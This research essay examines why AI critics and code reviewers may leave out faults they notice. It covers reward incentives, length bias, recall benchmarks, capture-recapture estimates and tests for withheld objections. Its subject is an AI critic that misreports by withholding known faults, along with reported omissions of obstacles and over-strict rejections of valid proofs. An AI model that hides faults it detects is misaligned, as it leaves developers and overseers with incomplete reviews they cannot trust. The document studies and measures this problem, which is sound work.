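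Rewarding a critic for finding no fault can discourage it from reporting real faults. In a task from *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model reviews short programs, half of them with an inserted bug. It earns 0.3 for calling any program correct, even a buggy one. To earn a separate reward, *r*, it has to give an input on which the program goes wrong. Before reinforcement learning, 61% of the model's proposed inputs were valid. At that rate, a model that was certain a program had a bug would earn an average of 0.61*r* by reporting it. If *r* were less than about 0.49, the model would do better to call the program correct. A similar problem could arise in code review if reviewers were rewarded for every clean review and had to prove each objection.

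None of these experiments reports separate results for how training changed a critic's recall of minor faults. Kong and colleagues come closest because they had experts label minor errors, but they report only how often the critic reached the right verdict. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests these newer models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, but this result does not establish what caused the omissions.

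Current models also differ widely in how readily they object. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting accepted 79% of valid proofs and rejected 73% of invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of valid proofs but rejected only 38% of invalid ones. GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. The models' training, whatever it was, did not make both of them reluctant to object.

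### Reward models that favor length

Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, which works against a preference for concise criticism. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that the answers people choose in preference data are longer than average, and that preference training can greatly amplify even a slight preference for length. A critic trained with a general-purpose reward model might therefore learn to write longer criticism, even if programmers would prefer it shorter.

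To show that this is a bias, researchers need to hold quality constant, because a longer answer may be better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school math problems, which can be answered correctly at short or long length. One set of correct answers averages 477 words. If a reward model prefers an incorrect answer to a correct one because of their lengths, it has a length bias. The study also cites evidence that the bias is not just an accidental association, since longer answers often contain more information.

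*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test set from a large collection of human votes on chatbot answers. It selects pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong. The test set excludes questions about code, so it doesn't directly measure how reward models judge code reviews.

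The pressure toward selectivity seems to have been stronger for CriticGPT. Its reward model learned from ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as well as ratings of critiques, yet CriticGPT made fewer comments than ChatGPT. This may be because the contractors were told to favor concision, and developers who don't give that instruction could end up with a critic that makes more comments than ChatGPT.

Length bias affects how many words a critic writes, while selectivity affects how many objections it makes, so the two pressures don't necessarily cancel out. A critic can satisfy both by making one safe objection and explaining it for 300 words. Raters like those in the NeurIPS padding trial might reward this, so developers should count a critic's objections as well as its words during training.

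Correcting a length bias can itself teach critics to leave out valid objections. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.002 points from a critique's score for every word. The penalty for a 50-word comment is then 0.1 points, whether it repeats an earlier comment or reports a new bug. If raters add only 0.05 points for a true but minor objection of that length, the critic will learn to omit it, even though including it would have raised the score before the correction.

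Length corrections have caused related problems in general-purpose reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes work by Bu and colleagues (2025) in which two methods made scores depend less on length but made the reward models worse at predicting people's choices. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts for which people wanted a longer answer. A request for a thorough code review is plausibly such a prompt. A developer could avoid penalizing thoroughness by correcting for the average number of words per objection instead of the length of the whole critique.

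## How to measure what a critic leaves out

The most direct way to measure what a critic leaves out is to check its recall against a list of faults from another source. The developer should report recall separately for serious and minor faults. The selective reviewer in the opening section found 30% of the faults overall, but 100% of the serious ones and 12.5% of the minor ones. A critic that overlooked faults at random could also score 30%, but it would be much more dangerous because it could miss serious faults.

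Someone should label the severity of each fault before the test, without seeing the critic's output. If the critic's own labels set the penalties, a critic that underrated a fault would be penalized less for omitting it. Even careful labels will be rough, since specialists often disagree about significance, as they did in the *Nature* study.

### What each list of faults misses

| Source of the list | Faults it tends to miss |
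|---|---|
| Faults inserted on purpose | Kinds that nobody thought to insert |
| Comments by past reviewers | Faults that the reviewers overlooked or chose not to mention |
| Bugs that people fixed later | Faults that never caused a reported problem |
| A pool of objections that experts checked | Faults that nobody raised, or that the experts thought too minor |

A tester who plants faults in a piece of work knows that they exist and can choose how serious each one is. But testers usually plant faults that matter, as OpenAI's contractors did for CriticGPT and medical researchers mostly did in test manuscripts. To find out whether a critic leaves out tedious objections, a tester has to plant tedious faults, such as a misleading variable name or a comment that no longer matches the code.

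Past reviewers' comments are realistic and easy to collect, but many reviewers leave out minor issues. An AI critic that omits the same issues could still score perfect recall against their comments. A more thorough critic would get no credit for naming them, and its precision would fall.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests AI reviewers on bugs that people later fixed. Pereira and colleagues start with bug reports and their fixes, then trace the lines each fix removed to the pull request that added them. The AI reviewer gets that pull request and has to find the bug. The manually checked version has 174 pull requests with one known bug each, though Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that they may contain other faults.

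In the benchmark's reported results, AI reviewers had the highest recall on high-severity bugs and the lowest on low-severity ones. But 93.1% of the bugs are of medium or high severity, so only about 12 are low-severity. Finding one more of those would raise recall on them by about 8 percentage points, so the benchmark can't measure recall on low-severity bugs precisely.

Expert-checked pools of issues are also incomplete. *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) extended an existing list of issues in 50 pull requests to 136 entries. Each time people reviewed the same pull requests again, they found real issues that the previous pass had missed, and there was no sign that the issues were running out.

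The researchers also examined comments from 20 AI tools that matched nothing on the list. They found 41 concerns that the list lacked but at least three independent tools had raised. Many of the most common ones were real bugs, including a security hole that five tools had reported. Others were true but minor, and the experts may have left them out deliberately.

Six of the issues on the list were not raised by any of the 20 tools. Four were minor style points that experienced reviewers would typically skip. The tools may have missed them, or found them and left them out.

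An incomplete list of faults makes a critic's precision look too low, because true objections that aren't on the list count as mistakes. It also makes recall look too high, because faults that both the critic and the list miss don't count as omissions.

### Recall when developers' fixes are the list

The second, much larger part of *CodeReviewBench* uses developers' behavior instead of an expert list. Every day it collects merged pull requests that AI tools have reviewed. A language model identifies the problems that developers fixed after the review and checks which ones the tool had pointed out. Recall is the share of these problems that the tool had pointed out.

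| Severity | Recall |
|---|---|
| Low | 35.4% |
| Medium | 36.9% |
| High | 38.1% |
| Critical | 37.7% |

The tools may neglect more minor faults than these figures suggest, because a fault enters this list only if a developer fixes it after the review, and developers often learn about a fault from the tool. Suppose a tool notices two serious and eight minor faults. Its recall is 100% if it posts all ten and the developer fixes them all, but also if it posts only the two serious ones and the developer fixes only those. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark never counts issues that both the tool and the developer missed.

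Recall depends much more on the size of a change than on severity. It fell from 59.9% on changes of at most 50 lines to 26.0% on changes of at least 1,000 lines, while precision fell only from 66.9% to 56.7%. To find out whether training made a critic more selective, developers should therefore test the versions from before and after training on the same changes.

### How the measure changes the ranking

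Pereira and colleagues compared two ways of reviewing the pull requests in *CR-Bench*. In one, a model read the change once and commented. In the other, the model did the same, then searched again for bugs it had missed and revised its comments. A second model judged whether each comment named the known bug, made another valid suggestion, or was noise. Noise included true but insignificant comments as well as false ones.

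| GPT-5.2 as reviewer | One reading | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|
| Known bugs found (recall) | 27.0% | 32.8% |
| Comments that name the known bug (precision) | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| Comments that are useful | 83.6% | 66.1% |
| Useful comments for each noisy one | 5.1 | 2.0 |

Repeated search ranks first on recall and precision, and a single reading ranks first on usefulness. The percentages imply that a single reading produced about 1,320 comments, including 1,057 valid suggestions about something other than the known bug. Repeated search produced about 1,118 comments, including 682 such suggestions. Repeated search therefore made about a third fewer of these suggestions despite its higher recall. Recall doesn't measure this loss because the list has only one bug per change.

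Many benchmarks combine precision *P* and recall *R* into one score:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}$$

A larger β gives recall more weight. With β = 1, precision and recall count equally, and the score is called F1. *CodeReviewBench* ranked 11 tools by developers' fixes using three values of β, and five of the tools show how much the choice of β matters.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Rank, β = 0.5 | Rank, β = 1 | Rank, β = 2 |
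|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 76.1% | 46.9% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Greptile | 72.8% | 37.4% | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Cursor | 68.5% | 34.5% | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Sourcery | 58.3% | 47.0% | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| CodeRabbit | 55.4% | 49.9% | 8 | 2 | 1 |

CodeRabbit rises from eighth to first when recall counts for more, and Greptile falls from second to seventh. The tools' precision rankings were fairly similar whether the researchers used developers' fixes or the expert list (a correlation of 0.69), but their F1 rankings were unrelated (−0.05). Most of the researchers work for Martian, the company that maintains the benchmark. One works for Greptile and another for Augment, and the benchmark evaluates both companies' tools.

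*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own reviewer with the review commands in Claude Code and Codex on 200 pull requests with 1,505 expert-verified comments. The table shows the results for OpenCodeReview and Claude Code, both using Claude Opus 4.6.

| | OpenCodeReview | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 889 | 5,980 |
| Verified comments matched | 301 | 435 |
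| Precision | 33.9% | 7.2% |
| Recall | 20.0% | 28.9% |
| F1 | 25.1% | 11.6% |

Li and colleagues rank the tools by F1, and OpenCodeReview wins with every model. Claude Code has higher recall with all five models that both tools used. With Opus 4.6, it would also win on the Fβ score if β were above about 2.6. A developer who has to read the comments would reasonably choose OpenCodeReview. A company that is grading code during training might prefer Claude Code, although some of its 5,545 unmatched comments must be false alarms.

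In the same test, when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview's comments fell from 889 to 465 and its verified matches from 301 to 176. Claude Code's comments fell from 5,980 to 1,200 and its matches from 435 to 191. Precision rose in both tools. This fits CodeRabbit's suspicion that Opus 4.8 withholds bugs it can find, but the model might instead have failed to notice the faults.

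### Estimating unseen faults from overlap

If no list of faults exists, two reviewers' results can give a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark and release the animals they catch, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method to software inspection by treating the faults each inspector finds as a catch.

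Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's faults. If that reviewer also found half of all the faults, the 15 they found are half the total, so there are 30. In general, when two reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ faults and share *m* of them, the estimate is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

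Together the reviewers found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, which leaves about 5 unseen. A common correction for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives an estimated total of 29.5 faults.

The estimate assumes that a fault one reviewer finds is no easier for the other to find than any other fault. Similar reviewers break this assumption. Suppose a program has 20 obvious faults, which each of two AI reviewers finds 90% of the time, and 20 subtle ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average:

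- Each reviewer finds 18 obvious faults and 2 subtle ones, for a total of 20.
- They share 16.2 obvious faults and 0.2 subtle ones, for a total of 16.4.
- The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 faults.
- The reviewers have found 23.6 different faults, so fewer than one seems to remain.

In fact, 16.4 faults remain. The formula underestimates this number because its estimate falls when reviewers agree, and these reviewers agree because they find the same faults easy to spot.

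Withholding has the same effect. If two critics have learned from similar ratings never to mention missing docstrings, neither will list any, however many there are. The formula then estimates only the number of faults that such critics would mention.

This is a practical concern because AI reviewers' criticisms overlap strongly, according to *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites the *Nature* study as evidence. Using models from different companies should help somewhat. When Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues ran one review program with three combinations of models, each combination found 48 of the issues on the expert list, but they found different numbers of issues in 34 of the 50 pull requests. Adding a human reviewer should help more, as long as they don't see the AI's comments first.

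Experiments with human inspectors show the same downward bias. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that capture-recapture underestimates the number of remaining faults because software inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds that no version of the method is accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimate is substantial.

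Some versions allow for differences between faults. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts the models into four types by whether they treat all faults as equally easy to find and all reviewers as equally skilled. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested such models on documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. They recommend a model in which some faults are harder to find than others, combined with a calculation called the jackknife. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues reviewed ten years of research in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* and found that most evaluations recommend the same combination.

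In its simplest form, the jackknife estimate is

$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{k-1}{k}f_1$$

Here *k* is the number of reviewers, *D* is the number of different faults they found, and *f*₁ is the number of faults that only one of them found. A high *f*₁ suggests that there are many other faults that no reviewer found. In the example with 20 obvious and 20 subtle faults, the jackknife estimate is about 27 with two reviewers and 31 with four, which is better than 24 but still well below the true total of 40. The estimate can't correct for faults that every critic withholds.

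Estimates can also be too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used two inspections of student projects' requirements documents and found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Poor matching also inflates estimates. If whoever compares the two lists in the first example recognizes only 8 of the 10 shared faults, the estimate rises from 30 to 37.5. False alarms that only one reviewer raises have the same effect, so someone should verify the objections before counting them.

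### Detecting a flaw and naming it

Recall and overlap don't show whether a critic noticed a fault it didn't mention. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI looked for a gap between the faults a model notices and those it mentions. They trained language models to answer questions, to judge whether an answer had any flaw, and to write a critique naming one. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the setting is a video game.

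The researchers compared the models' ability to detect flaws with their ability to name them by measuring how much each helped in choosing between two answers.

1. A model writes two answers to the same question.
2. It estimates the probability that each answer is flawed, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower probability.
3. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer. People judge whether the critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism.
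4. The researchers compare the quality of the answers that the two methods kept.

If choosing answers by the probabilities gives better results than choosing by the critiques, the model may be detecting flaws that it doesn't name. Saunders and colleagues found this gap in text summarization, and it didn't shrink in larger models. They also found it on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which a critique has to name a condition that the answer fails to meet. On addition and a reading test, choosing by the critiques gave better results.

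Saunders and colleagues conclude that the models may have knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques". This measurement doesn't distinguish between the two cases, and a critic that can't put a problem into words needs different training from one that can but doesn't.

A gap might not reflect knowledge of particular flaws. The researchers point out that a model could predict a flaw without finding one, by recognizing the writing style of a person whose summaries are often poor. The critiques had a small advantage in the other direction, because people checked them and could throw out bad guesses.

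These models learned by imitating human examples, without the preference training that CriticGPT received. A critic can therefore fail to name flaws it detects before any rater has rewarded it for saying less. To attribute such omissions to preference training, researchers need to measure the same critic before and after that training.

McAleese and colleagues tried to measure how much CriticGPT might detect but not report. They trained separate models to tell whether someone had inserted a bug in a piece of code. The critics often succeeded where these detectors failed, which made the measurement difficult. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

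A detector's score therefore can't serve as an upper limit on what a critic knows. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training detectors wasn't enough to extract that knowledge, and left the gap to future work. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that the code had a bug, not which bug the critic had noticed.

### Asking the critic what it left out

A more direct test is to let the critic finish its review and then ask which faults it noticed but didn't mention. For example, a developer could insert 100 minor faults into a set of programs and run the test on a critic before and after preference training. An answer would count only if it named an inserted fault.

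| Hypothetical result | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named in the critique | 60 | 35 | −25 |
| Added when asked | 5 | 27 | +22 |
| Noticed in total | 65 | 62 | −3 |

Ordinary recall falls from 60% to 35%, but this overstates the critic's loss of skill, because it still noticed 62 of the faults. Of the 25 that disappeared from its critiques, 3 are due to the critic noticing less and 22 to it withholding more. The developer might recover most of the 22 by changing the critic's instructions or by putting minor points in a separate list.

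With only 100 faults, the loss of 3 could easily be due to chance. If the two sets of results vary independently, the 95% margin of error for that loss is about 13 faults in either direction. The margin for the increase of 22 is about 10, so the increase is probably real.

A harder problem is that the question may prompt the critic to search again, so some of the 27 faults it adds might be ones it hadn't noticed during the review. The same doubt applies to CriticGPT's forced comments, and several controls can reduce it.

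- The developer can repeat the original request without asking about omissions. Critics vary from run to run, so if a second ordinary review names 10 new faults, some of the 27 probably reflect chance as well.
- A fresh copy of the critic can read the program and the finished critique and say what is missing. The copy took no part in the review, so everything it adds comes from a new search. If it adds 20 faults, only 7 of the 27 exceed what a new search would find. This is a cautious estimate, because the copy would probably also find faults that the original critic noticed and withheld.
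- The developer can remove the program from the conversation before asking. The critic then has only its critique and any notes to work from, so it can't search the program again. It may also lose track of faults that it noticed but never wrote down.
- The same question about programs without the inserted faults shows how often the critic guesses. If it reports a missing docstring in 10% of programs that have all their docstrings, some of its correct answers are probably guesses too.

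Notes or drafts written before a critic is asked what it noticed are better evidence than its answers. If a draft mentions a missing docstring and the final critique doesn't, the critic noticed it. The critic may also have noticed problems that its notes don't mention.

The test can also understate withholding. Training that discourages minor objections might make a critic less likely to mention them even when asked, so the developer would count a withheld fault as one the critic missed. Asking yes-or-no questions about particular lines, some of them faultless, could reveal some of these withheld faults. But each question also directs the critic's attention to a line, so the critic may detect a fault that it missed during the review.

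Testing serious faults as well as minor ones would help identify why a critic withholds points. If the cause is raters' impatience with tedious points, withholding should increase mainly for minor faults. An increase for serious faults too would suggest that the critic tends to avoid objecting in general.

### EquiReview-R and its separate measures

Zhang, Li and colleagues developed EquiReview-R, an AI system that revises reviews of research papers. For each paper, they use separate yes-or-no measures for major omissions and major overcritiques. A major omission occurs if a later search finds a valid major problem that the review omits, or if the system marks the review as finished while a major question remains open. A major overcritique occurs if the review keeps a major objection that judges think it should remove or substantially narrow.

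An objection is major if settling it could change a main claim, the interpretation of a central result, or the credibility of the main evaluation. Two reviews can have the same total number of failures even though one needs an objection added and the other needs one removed.

EquiReview-R starts with a long review from another AI system, E3, and works in four stages.

1. It examines each unresolved objection, recording the part of the paper concerned, the best evidence for and against the objection, and what would settle the matter. It then keeps, narrows, merges or removes the objection, or marks it as unresolved.
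2. It freezes the revised review and searches for missing objections in two ways. One search reads the paper without seeing the review, and the other uses the review to look for aspects it hasn't covered.
3. It adds the valid new objections and merges duplicates.
4. It decides whether to stop, continue with another round, or defer to someone with more information or expertise.

For example, an objection might claim that the researchers used test data to choose their model. EquiReview-R looks for the passage on model selection and checks whether the researchers consulted the test results. It may then keep the objection, narrow it to a complaint about unclear reporting, or remove it because the paper answers it.

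In the evaluation, a separate search looks for omissions only after EquiReview-R has fixed both its review and its decision to stop, so the system can't influence the list of missing objections used to judge it. Zhang, Li and colleagues also fixed their method and statistical analysis before testing the system on 271 papers it hadn't seen.

They compared it with E3 and with a version of E3 that had about as much computation as EquiReview-R but used it to generate more criticism.

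| | E3 | E3 with more computation | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Papers with a major overcritique | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| Coverage of known issues | 95.4% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| Objections shown per paper | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |

EquiReview-R cut overcritique by 7.4 percentage points compared with E3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 11.6). Coverage was almost unchanged, although reviews showed 4.7 fewer objections on average. The extra computation alone didn't reduce overcritique, because E3 used it to write longer reviews that had slightly more.

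Removing the revision stage raised overcritique to 14.2%. Removing the search that ignores the review raised omissions to 17.5%, and removing the search that uses the review raised them to 16.7%. In a separate test with inserted problems, EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the problems and raised false objections on 3.3% of clean papers. E3 with more computation found 96.7% but raised false objections on 10.8% of clean papers.

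The system declared 142 of the 271 reviews finished. The later search found omissions in 8 of these, or 5.6%, and the researchers put the upper limit on the true rate at 9.9%, just below their target of 10%. A rule that used only the review's length to decide when to stop missed the target, with an upper limit of 13.2%. A rule that ignored length and used evidence and uncertainty met it, which supports the view that length is a poor guide to completeness.

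Both main measures count only major problems, so the results don't show whether the 4.7 objections that EquiReview-R dropped from each review included some that were minor but correct. Each measure also treats a paper with one failure the same as a paper with five.

The results also depend on AI judges. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, assessed the objections, and a third model from the same family, GPT-5.6 Sol, settled their disagreements, which occurred on 30.3% of items. Luna and Terra agreed more about whether an objection was valid (0.74) than about how much it mattered (0.52), much like the scientists in the *Nature* study. Items on which Luna and Terra agreed about importance accounted for 75% of the measured reduction in overcritique.

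Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that models from one family may share mistakes, and they call for checks by other models and by human experts. The omission rate also depends on how thorough the later search is. If that search misses the same kinds of problem as EquiReview-R, the rate will be too low, just as overlap estimates are too low when reviewers are similar.

EquiReview-R keeps a permanent history of every objection. When it removes or merges one, the objection disappears from the review readers see but stays in the history, with the evidence and the reason for the change. The developers have released a collection of these histories, ReviewTrace, which contains 1,900 recorded versions of reviews and 35,292 judgments. ReviewTrace keeps the judges' separate opinions even where they disagreed.

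An outsider can use these records to check what a shorter review left out. An expert could take 200 removed objections, decide which were true, and label each by severity. If 50 were true but minor, a quarter of the sample would be omissions that recall on major problems doesn't measure. Companies that filter code review comments could run the same audit if they kept every draft comment and the reason for blocking it. But the records contain only objections that the system drafted, so an audit would still miss any fault the model detected but didn't write down.
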